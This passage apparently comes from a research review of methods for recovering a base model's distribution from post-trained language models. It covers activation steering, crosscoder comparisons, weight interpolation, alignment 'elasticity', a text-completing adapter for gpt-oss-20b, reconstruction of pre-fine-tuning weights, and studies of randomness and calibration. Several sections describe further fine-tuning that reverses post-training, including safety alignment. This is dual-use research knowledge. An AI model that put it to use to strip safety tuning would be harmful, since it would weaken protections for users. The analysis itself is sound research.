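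*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason, based on a model's internal features, to expect that steering away from the assistant will produce another persona. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features that often have a recognisable meaning. It compared the features active in the tuned model Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, played an assigned persona or wrote a story. At the middle layer examined, the assistant shared 44 features with the personas but only 7 with the stories. In this model, at least, a persona keeps many of the assistant's features, while story characters mostly lack them.

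Replacing the assistant with a named character may therefore leave many of the effects of post-training in place. Story writing is further from the assistant by this measure, but it still doesn't match the base model's distribution, because the stories were a tuned model's responses to requests.

A model's position on the axis can't settle the question either. *ContextEcho* (2026) steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant after its behaviour had drifted in long coding sessions. The activations returned towards their usual position, but a judge's scores for the model's behaviour didn't show a matching return. This result, from one layer of one model, shows that steering can move activations as intended without producing the intended behaviour.

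### Strength and coherence

A steering vector has to be strong enough to change behaviour but not so strong that it makes the output incoherent. Lu and colleagues report that output quality fell when they steered far enough from the assistant. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, limited the steering strength to 0.3 times the length of the activation because stronger steering degraded the output. Neither result gives a general threshold, so the strength has to be tested for each new vector, layer and model.

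*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text became incoherent sooner and more abruptly when steering amplified a character trait than when it suppressed one towards neutral. A standard test of instruction following failed to detect the early breakdowns, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that steered text is coherent.

Strong steering can reduce variety. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses how next-token probabilities change with steering strength and describes a "sweet spot" in which the desired tokens gain probability before the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. Recovering the base model's distribution therefore can't be done simply by increasing the strength until all traces of the assistant are gone.

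### How much tuning changed inside the model

A single vector could not plausibly undo post-training if post-training had replaced most of a model's internal features. Researchers have compared the features of base and tuned models using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a direction in the base model and another in the tuned model. A feature whose base direction has zero length appears to exist only in the tuned model.

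*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most were artifacts. Its training penalises the length of each feature's direction in each model, which can shrink the base direction to zero even when the base model uses the feature. Training that instead limits the number of active features avoided most of these errors and still found genuine chat-specific features, such as ones for refusals and for false statements by the user.

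They then tested how much of the chat model's behaviour these features explain. They took the base model's activations, added features from the dictionary, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. Adding the full dictionary closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens they counted. On those early tokens, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50%, and adding the other half closed only 6%.

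The chat template accounted for much of the effect. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations only at template tokens, and the base model's elsewhere, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the features. This fits the finding that tuned models' outputs change a lot without the template.

So tuning seems to have added relatively few important new features to the many that base and tuned models share. Other steering results suggest the same. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) found that vectors computed on tuned models also improved base models' instruction following, sometimes more than the base models' own vectors did. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that training a model to reason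 draws on representations the base model already had.

However, a base model and its chat version can share features and still assign different probabilities to the same text. Minder and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different contexts, and such a change could alter every prediction. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed.

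Crosscoders can also miss changes altogether. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several crosscoders on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Its own version, which reserves part of the dictionary for features the base and fine-tuned models don't share, found the relevant change in all ten, while one earlier method found it in six.

Minder and colleagues also ran their experiment from base to chat. Recovery would need the reverse, starting from the tuned model's activations and targeting the base model's predictions. They left the features most relevant to that, the ones that exist only in the base model, largely unexplored.

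### One vector for every context

A steering vector is the same in every context, but the behaviour delta (the change in log-probabilities from base to tuned model) varies. This problem is easiest to see at the last layer, where the network computes each token's logit by multiplying the activation by a fixed set of weights for that token. If we ignore a final rescaling step, adding a vector there adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's logit, whatever the text so far. Yang fitted fixed token bonuses of this kind to web text, and in the pairs described earlier they recovered at most 10% of the loss that post-training had added.

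In the invented example below, post-training has sharpened the model's answers to two yes-or-no questions. The fixed shift lowers the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 2.1, which is the exact correction for question 1.

| Probability of "yes" | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Tuned model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model with the fixed shift | 0.70 | 0.006 |

The shift makes question 2 worse, because its "yes" needed to become more likely. No other fixed shift works for both questions, because sharpening multiplies the gaps between logits and adding a constant can't reverse that.

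Steering at a middle layer is more flexible because the remaining layers process the shifted activation together with the context, so the same vector could favour "yes" in one place and "no" in another. But the vector is a difference of averages, so it captures only the typical change, and its construction doesn't ensure that the later layers turn it into the right correction for each context.

Steering also shifts the tuned model's activations without spreading them out. If a base model's completions range in voice from consultants to preachers, while a tuned model's all cluster near the consultants, subtracting a constant vector moves the whole cluster towards the preachers. Recovering the base model's distribution would require widening the cluster.

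Some methods let the shift depend on the activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes one that replaces the activation $a$ with $Wa+b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. Such a map could be fitted to convert a tuned model's activations into its base model's activations on the same text. Fitting it would also require the base model, but it would be a good test of whether the tuned model still retains the base distribution.

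### Comparisons with people and with the unsteered model

Jeong and colleagues steered models to imitate the users who talk to assistants, and compared the results with real users' messages rather than a base model's output. They had each model reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, and used the difference in activations as a "user" vector. Steering Qwen 3.5 9B with this vector made its messages shorter and more casual. Their similarity to real users' messages, scored on a 5-point scale, rose from 1.51 to 3.76 at the best-performing layers.

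The frequencies were much less accurate than the style. When the model had to predict the turn at which a user would give up on a conversation, it predicted an early exit in 48% of conversations without steering and 67% with it. It named the exact turn in 4.4% of conversations without steering, at most 5.9% at intermediate strengths, and 4.4% again at the highest strength. In simulated tutoring sessions, steering exaggerated the behaviours described in the users' profiles by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real users, and it could blur the differences between individuals.

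Other studies aim for variety rather than a match to the base model. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six tuned models on a creativity task in which they name unrelated words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Activation steering reduced this concentration, though less than the weight-editing method the study proposes. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) steers parallel generations to differ more from one another.

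Researchers measure how steering changes next-token distributions relative to the unsteered model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on neutral sentences to compare interventions of equal size. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) penalises the same kind of divergence to keep the steered model close to the original. To study recovery, one would instead measure divergence from the base model and look for the steering strength that minimises it. Gemma 2 27B would be a good first model to test, since its base and post-trained versions are both public and Lu and colleagues have already extracted its Assistant Axis.

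## Changing the weights back

Changing the weights can alter predictions differently in each context, as post-training did, whereas activation steering adds the same vector in every context. Anyone who has the base model can load its weights. Without it, one can train the tuned model further on ordinary text, or compare several models that others fine-tuned from the same weights. Further training can make a tuned model complete text much as a base model does, but this is a weaker result than matching the base model's probabilities.

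### Scaling the update

With both models available, one can subtract the base weights from the tuned weights and add back any fraction of the difference:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha>1$ exaggerates the tuning.

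Jang and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ on two lineages, using the five target distributions from their sampling tests. They gave every version the base model's prompt with three worked examples, so only the weights varied. The Qwen2.5 update covers all of post-training, while the OLMo 2 update covers only supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the mean TV distance from the target and the mean probability of the model's top answer.

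| Share of the update ($\alpha$) | Qwen2.5, TV | Qwen2.5, top answer | OLMo 2, TV | OLMo 2, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.588 | 0.236 | 0.395 |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.609 | 0.234 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.635 | 0.254 | 0.431 |
| 0.75 | 0.379 | 0.702 | 0.274 | 0.456 |
| 1 | 0.459 | 0.849 | 0.317 | 0.477 |
| 1.25 | 0.519 | 0.947 | 0.410 | 0.550 |

The damage grows gradually, without a threshold, but faster than in proportion to the update. Applying half of the Qwen2.5 update caused about 36% of the increase in distance and only 18% of the increase in the top answer's probability. In OLMo 2, going 25% past the released checkpoint increased the distance by 0.093, more than the 0.081 from the whole update.

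This is good evidence that the tuning update causes the failure, since nothing else changed. It isn't a recovery method, because the formula requires the base weights. The distances are also measured from the targets in the prompt, so they don't show how close the intermediate models come to the base model's own answers. One also can't take the update from a smaller pair of models, as one can with logits, because weight matrices have different shapes in models of different sizes.

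### The argument that tuned models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, claim that further training tends to return a tuned model to its pretrained distribution. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the tendency of a more heavily tuned model to return to that distribution faster when trained in the opposite direction. If they are right, a little extra training could recover the base distribution.

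Their theoretical argument treats a language model as a data compressor. A model that gives the next token a probability $p$ can encode that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a likely token costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. Reducing the training loss is therefore the same as compressing the training text better. Ji and colleagues then treat a model trained on several datasets as a single compressor for all of them, which uses the pooled probability of each outcome:

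$$p=\frac{\sum_i |D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Ji and colleagues consider a model pretrained on a dataset $D_1$, post-trained on a much smaller dataset $D_2$, and then fine-tuned on a still smaller dataset $D_3$. According to their theorem, as $D_3$ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both $D_1$ and $D_2$, but its compression of $D_2$ worsens faster by a factor of roughly $|D_1|/|D_2|$, the ratio of the datasets' sizes. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as post-training data, compression of the post-training data worsens about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

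The theorem assumes that the vocabulary has two tokens and that probability within each dataset follows a Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues name the second assumption as the main limitation of their theory.

A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't support the claim that further training restores the base model. It implies that further training erases post-training quickly, but adding $D_3$ to the pool shrinks the shares of $D_1$ and $D_2$ by the same proportion and moves the pooled probability towards $D_3$. The result therefore resembles the base model only where $D_3$ does.

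Pooling also underestimates the effect of post-training. If the pretraining data gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and the post-training data gives it 0.95, a pool with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as post-training data gives 0.700025. Real tuned models change much more. The obvious reason is that developers train in stages, so the most recent data has far more influence than its size suggests. Pooling is more plausible for contexts that pretraining text hardly contains, such as the chat template, because most of the data for those contexts would come from post-training.

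### Experiments on elasticity

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues ran one pass of supervised fine-tuning and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

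The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different training text, so the lower loss might only mean that the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict. All three checkpoints had also been tuned to some degree, so none of the comparisons tested training a model back to the base model.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured the share of generated text that a classifier labelled positive. Models trained on more positive reviews started with a higher share, but it fell faster before the decline slowed. A parallel test with safe and unsafe conversations showed the same pattern. Rebound was also stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

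Ji and colleagues interpret the quick fall as a return to the pretrained distribution and the slower decline as resistance near it. However, a base model writes both positive and negative reviews, and training on negative reviews pushes any model towards negative text. A score that can't go below zero also tends to flatten as it falls. The decline would support their interpretation only if it slowed near the base model's score, and even then the two models would match on only one feature of their text.

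Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant measurements in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, although they were looking for ways to prevent the drift. They further fine-tuned two already tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers, chosen in three ways, and measured the KL divergence of each resulting model from the base model and from the original tuned model. The gradient size in the table is how strongly an example pushes on the weights.

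| Model and training examples | KL, base model | KL, original tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, gradients near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradients near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both families, as elasticity predicts, the examples that moved the model furthest from its tuned version also left it closest to its base version. The table doesn't include the divergence between the base and tuned models before the extra training, so it doesn't show what fraction of that distance the models covered. The Llama models stayed much closer to the tuned version than to the base.

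The training may also have moved the tuned models closer to their base models just by teaching them to give short answers, without uncovering anything. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, which clashed with the tuned models' wordy style. Base models can be terse too, as Lake and colleagues found with Llama 2.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the tuned weights back to the base weights. In each part of the network they examined, they used the 1,000 weights that post-training had changed most. In one part of Qwen2.5's last layer, the cosine similarity between the gradients and the direction back to the base weights was 0.119 for the large-gradient examples and 0.104 for the moderate ones. In the middle layers, the two groups did not differ. They take this as preliminary support that examples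 with large gradients partly reverse what post-training did to the last layer, but note that the correlations are modest and that the affected parts differ between the two models.

### A text-completing version of gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released an adaptation of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models. According to VentureBeat (2025), he reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small update should be enough to bring back the base model's behaviour. He trained the update on around 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

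The update is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). This method trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and replaces a large weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, which takes far fewer new parameters than changing every entry of $W$. According to the *gpt-oss-20b-base* model card, the update has 60,162,048 parameters, or 0.3% of the model's roughly 21 billion.

The card includes samples but no measurements. The samples look like web text. The adapted model continued "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, as a base model might. It continued a bare web address with a string of advertising parameters, and a greeting with a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. It did less well on the opening of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which it began correctly before writing "outgimbling" instead of "outgrabe" and inventing lines. A base model of this size would probably know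 such a widely copied poem, although one sample is weak evidence about the adapted model's probabilities.

VentureBeat reports that Morris claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error". He told critics that he hadn't recovered its weights. Recovering the distribution without the weights is possible in principle, since different weights can produce the same probabilities. In short tests, the adapted model reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word.

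The reproduced excerpts are strong evidence that knowledge from pretraining survived, because the model couldn't have learned those books from 20,000 web documents. They are weaker evidence that the update recovered the base model's distribution, because a model can recite a passage if it ranks the right token first at every step, whatever probabilities it gives to the alternatives. VentureBeat also gives no figure for the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, so it isn't clear that the update was needed to produce the passages.

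The adapted model kept some of the assistant's behaviour. When prompted with a conversation between a human and an assistant, it sometimes still answered like a polite chatbot. With the original chat template, it could still do reasoning tasks, though less well. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News argued that the update had removed the model's assumption that every text is a conversation but had left everything it had learned about the assistant character. This reading is plausible, and the result resembles the effect of leaving out the chat template. However, assistant-like replies to a conversation don't prove that the recovery failed, since a base model can also give such replies when the prompt contains plain role labels.

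### Rebuilding weights from several fine-tuned versions

Low-rank updates also make it possible to calculate the original weights directly in some cases. Suppose several people have fine-tuned the same model with LoRA and published the results but the original is unavailable. Each published matrix is the original plus a different low-rank update:

$$W_i=W+M_i$$

Subtracting one version from another cancels $W$ and leaves the difference between two updates. Averaging the versions gives $W$ plus the average update, rather than $W$ itself. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) introduces Spectral DeTuning, which looks for a single matrix $W$ that leaves a low-rank remainder when subtracted from each version. It starts from an estimate of $W$ and finds the best low-rank approximation to each remainder. It then subtracts these approximations from the versions, averages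 the results to get a better estimate of $W$, and repeats the steps from there.

One experiment used five fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion from an online marketplace. It measured error with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. A single fine-tuned version scored 0.514 against the original model, the average of five versions scored 0.482, and Spectral DeTuning scored 0.009.

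When this works, it also recovers the earlier model's distribution, because the same weights give the same probabilities in every context. But the method returns the weights that the fine-tuned versions started from, which may not be a base model's. Hugging Face, the site that hosts Morris's model, listed 125 fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b. They all start from OpenAI's release, so the method would at best recover gpt-oss-20b itself, with all its post-training. Recovering a hidden base model this way would take several models tuned directly from it with low-rank updates. If a developer changes all the weights freely in post-training, the differences from the base model don't have the low rank that the method requires.

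### Uncovering the old distribution or teaching a new one

We can't tell from the small size of Morris's update whether it uncovered the base distribution. The update is small compared with the model's 21 billion parameters, but not compared with its training data. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the update had about three adjustable numbers per token, which is ample for learning how often web pages contain adverts, comments or quiz questions. But the documents contain far too little data to teach a model English or world history from scratch, so the original weights must have supplied most of what the adapted model knows.

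The most likely answer is therefore a mixture. The update probably uncovers much of what the model knows about how a particular text continues, while teaching it a new mix of topics and formats. Some controls could separate the two, although most of them need a lineage with a public base model:

| Control | Expected if the update uncovers the old distribution | Expected if it teaches a new one |
|---|---|---|
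| Measure distance from the base model on text unlike the training documents, such as code or other languages | The distance falls there too | The distance falls mainly on web text |
| Train two copies on very different collections of text | Both copies end up close to the same distribution | Each copy resembles its own collection |
| Look for quirks of the base model that the training documents don't contain | The quirks return | The quirks stay missing |

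The base model should also get the same extra training, to show how much the documents alone change a model that has never been an assistant. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to compare his results with tuned models such as Qwen's. The Qwen2.5 base models are public, so Qwen2.5 would be a good choice for these controls.

Training a model to match an earlier checkpoint may not restore it exactly, even when that checkpoint is available. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) follows a multilingual model through three short rounds of post-training and tests it on reading-comprehension questions in Indic languages. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 50.44 after the first round and 17.67 after the second. The third round trained the model to match the next-token probabilities of its first-round checkpoint, which raised the score to 47.13 and recovered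 90% of the loss. The model's answers were still longer than the checkpoint's. Morris had only samples of web text to train on, not the original model's probabilities.

No base checkpoint of gpt-oss-20b is public, so no one outside OpenAI can measure the distance to it directly. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) offers a check that doesn't need a base model. If a model has learned the distribution of human text, its perplexity on human text should be roughly the same as on its own samples. An assistant with low perplexity on its own samples but high perplexity on human text would fail. But a model that gave every token the same probability would pass, because its perplexity would be the same on any text. Morris trained on web text from FineWeb, so passing the check on web pages would show a match to FineWeb rather than to OpenAI's base model.

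Choosing web text means guessing what OpenAI used for pretraining. Kwon and Zou found that GPT-OSS models given almost no prompt wrote about mathematics or programming more than half the time. Training on web pages would probably reduce that share. This would bring the adapted model closer to the base model if the base model wrote mostly ordinary web text, but further from it if the focus on mathematics and programming came from pretraining.

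## Imitated randomness

Asking a model for a random number is an unreliable test of recovery. Post-training usually narrows the answers to a few numbers, but some methods make tuned models choose almost perfectly at random by means unrelated to the base model's probabilities. Base models aren't good random number generators either.

### Favourite answers

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for uniformly random values, with no persona and no stated percentages. They made 200 separate calls for each kind of value at temperature 1.

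| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Different answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 15 of 100 |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 2 of 2 |

When they asked for a decimal between 0 and 1, the answers averaged 0.55 and all fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

When the prompt banned its favourite number or letter by name, GPT-4o always obeyed but switched to a new favourite. With 42 banned, it chose 37 in 52% of calls, and with 7 banned, it chose 3 in 71%. The bias therefore extends beyond a single over-popular answer, since banning that answer would otherwise have left an even spread.

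Other tuned models also overuse particular numbers between 1 and 100, but the numbers differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in every call, Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89%. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the number 1 in 33% of calls. GPT-5.4 spread its answers most widely, but its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls, eleven times the uniform rate. The most common answer probably depends on each developer's training. These tests included no base models, so they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

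### How random base models are

West and Potts made that comparison within one lineage. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned versions were Meta's Instruct model and three models from the Tülu 3 project, one each after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the full recipe. They tested every version at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

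The base models were much closer to uniform than the tuned ones, but significantly further from it than real random numbers. West and Potts measured distance from uniform with the chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts move away from an even split. It was roughly ten or more times larger for the tuned models than for the base models. The Instruct models answered 7 most of the time. Every 70B version was further from uniform than its 8B counterpart. The base models received the request without a chat template and sometimes in slightly different words, which may account for some of the gap between base and tuned models.

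The base models' most common answer was also 7, though by a much smaller margin. People favour 7 too, as the psychologists who questioned passers-by found, and base models learn from what people write. People are also said to choose 37 often, which was GPT-4o's second choice, but the psychology studies that West and Potts cite are about 7. The base models therefore seem to reproduce human habits mildly, and post-training exaggerates at least the preference for 7. In Ansari's Qwen3-1.7B pair, however, the favourite changed during tuning.

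West and Potts also checked whether the base models did better only because their probabilities were more spread out. They raised the temperature of the 8B tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Every tuned model was still further from uniform than the base model. West and Potts conclude that the higher temperature mostly moved probability to tokens that weren't valid answers.

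### Lists that look fair

In a second experiment, the models had to give ten random numbers in one reply. Pooled over many replies, the numbers became much more evenly distributed, and the three 70B Tülu models were closer to uniform than the base model (chi-squared values of 18 to 23, against 29).

But the tuned models' individual lists weren't random. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, and only about one set in 650 contains none. Three was also the most common count for the base models, but for every tuned model it was zero. People avoid repeats in the same way when they make up random sequences. As with the die rolls in Zhang and colleagues' lists, the problem doesn't show in the pooled counts.

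Such patterns are a weakness in competitive games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. A random player would break even. The 70B base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points, and the tuned versions' by 21 to 50 points. In hide-and-seek, where random hiding gives a net score of 71, the base model scored 51 and the tuned versions scored between −38 and 6. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a habit West and Potts also attribute to people.

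A poetry contest between three 70B models showed a related pattern. Human judges chose the base model as the most original on all four topics, but never as the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This is consistent with the idea that training on human ratings favours typical text, though the contest involved only 60 poems.

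### Computing a choice from a random string

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, describe a prompt that makes tuned models much better at random choices without an outside source of random numbers. It tells the model to write a random string and then use the string to choose. For a choice between A at 70% and B at 30%, the model might do the following:

1. Write a string such as "q7Zk".
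2. Add up the standard character codes, 113 + 55 + 90 + 107 = 365.
3. Divide by 10 and keep the remainder, 5.
4. Answer A if the remainder is 0 to 6, and B if it is 7 to 9.

The prompt leaves the arithmetic to the model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mostly added codes in this way when the options had equal chances. When the chances were unequal, it often used a more complicated formula that also depends on each character's position.

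The string can be quite biased and still give a nearly fair result. Suppose the model calls heads when the sum of the character codes is even, and each character independently has an even code 70% of the time. A one-character string gives heads 70% of the time, a four-character string 51.3%, and a ten-character string 50.005%. Misaki and Akiba prove more generally that the error shrinks as the string gets longer, provided that the individual characters aren't too biased. A second proof covers strings whose characters depend on one another, if the model uses a suitable hash function.

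They compared the method with a plain request on five stated distributions. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over ten runs of 100 calls. The last row shows the unavoidable error of 100 random draws.

| Method | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Three equal options | 10/20/70 | Nine options, one at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 15.6 | 117.3 | 60.6 | 113.1 | 290.3 |
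| GPT-4o, random string | 4.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain request | 36.1 | 69.6 | 106.3 | 49.5 | 138.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, random string | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o did far better here than when Jang and colleagues had it choose by making up a number between 0 and 1. On two of their five targets, the model's answer usually didn't match the number it had written. A string of many characters apparently gives the model more randomness than a single number does.

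The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors. Against ten strong bots that could see the full history of moves, a model using it scored close to zero on average over matches of 100 games. A model that Misaki and Akiba only told to choose randomly did worse.

They report three weaknesses. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong. Some models use only part of the string, so the choice is biased again if the model looks only at the first character and that character is always the same digit. This happened with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The method doesn't help on questions with one correct answer, where it could distract the model. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, whose training method is described below, tried the prompt on their own benchmark and found that it was brittle, depended on the model and took more computation per sample than a direct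 answer.

### Variety from a list

Misaki and Akiba also tested a version of the prompt for open-ended requests on the NoveltyBench benchmark, collecting eight answers to each question from DeepSeek-R1. On average, 6.19 of the eight were distinct with the random string, compared with 4.70 when the prompt only asked for a diverse answer. *String Seed of Thought*, a short summary from Sakana AI, where both researchers work, states that the method outperformed the alternatives in all six categories. In the detailed results, it came first in four and tied for first in two.

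In most of the 800 responses that Misaki and Akiba classified, the model produced this variety by listing possible answers in its reasoning and using the string to pick one. For creative requests, it more often wrote a template and filled in each part separately.

Picking by remainder gives every item about the same chance, like any random choice from an unweighted list. The tuned model also chooses the items, so neither the options nor their weights come from the base distribution.

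### Training models to sample

Two groups instead trained models to have this ability. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, call their method Calibration Fine-Tuning. By calibration they mean that a model's output probabilities match a requested distribution, not how often events happen.

Their training prompts ask for one number from a named mathematical distribution with given parameters. They used 1,988 prompts from 24 families of distributions and kept 12 other families for testing. They tried two kinds of training, both of which update only a low-rank adapter:

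- The soft-target version calculates the correct probability of every possible next token. If the valid answers are 10, 12 and 20, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token, then the first digit should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6.
- The hard-target version draws numbers from the distribution and trains on them as ordinary text, which took about ten times as many updates.

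The tests covered 12 tuned models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. On unfamiliar distributions, both versions reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four. The effect also carried over to 102 requests in ordinary language, such as naming a random city. The measures for these requests were the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability and the share of distinct answers among 100. The table gives the soft-target results.

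| Model | First tokens, before | First tokens, after | Different answers, before | Different answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 536 | 11% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 | 63 | 6% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 | 289 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29 | 86 | 36% | 19% |

A wider choice of first tokens doesn't guarantee more varied answers, as Llama 3.2 3B's results show. The training also substantially lowered scores on school mathematics and, for most models, the combined score on five benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench, but their usefulness score fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

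Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small model that prompting had helped only a little. Their algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of 64 answers to the same prompt, gives each a reward and subtracts the group's average. Scoring the group as a whole doesn't work, because every answer then gets the same reward and the subtraction leaves zero. They instead reward each answer $i$ according to how rare its outcome $x_i$ is among the others:

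$$A_i = 2\,\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the target probability and $\hat p_{-i}$ is the share of the other 63 answers with the same outcome. If the target is 30% heads and 48 of the 64 answers are heads, each heads answer gets a reward of −0.89 and each tails answer gets +0.92, before the subtraction. Training therefore makes tails more likely. A simpler reward based only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare worked about as well, except on distributions with many rare outcomes.

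Training used 80 targets from five families of distributions, including coins, and one run took about an hour on a single GPU. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training lowered the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041. The next table covers 100 targets from five families not used in training. Excess TV is the measured TV distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. MMLU and IFEval are the tests of knowledge and instruction following used earlier.

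| Method | Excess TV | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning with the new reward | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Verbalized sampling only reduced the error to 0.518. The new reward did best, reducing it to 0.376 while preserving the model's other abilities, but that is still a large error. The reward worked much better when Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns and on national opinion surveys, where it removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts. When they deleted the stated probabilities from those prompts, so that the model had to infer them from details such as the respondent's country, the reward still removed 56% to 69%.

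### Why good randomness isn't recovery

The random-string prompt is the simplest example because it doesn't change the model. GPT-4o's score of 117.3 on the 30/70 coin is exactly what a model gets by choosing the more likely side every time, and the score didn't vary across the ten runs. With the string, the same weights came close to the requested split. The collapse returns as soon as the instruction is removed, though a user who saw only the second result might conclude that it had gone. The method also doesn't show what the base model would have answered to a question that doesn't ask for randomness.

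Training does change the weights, so it could in principle move a model back towards its base, but the targets in both studies come from mathematical formulas, urns and surveys. The same training would push models from any lineage towards the same answers, whatever their base models predicted. Jang and colleagues found that base models miss some stated targets, so the training can even push a model away from its base.

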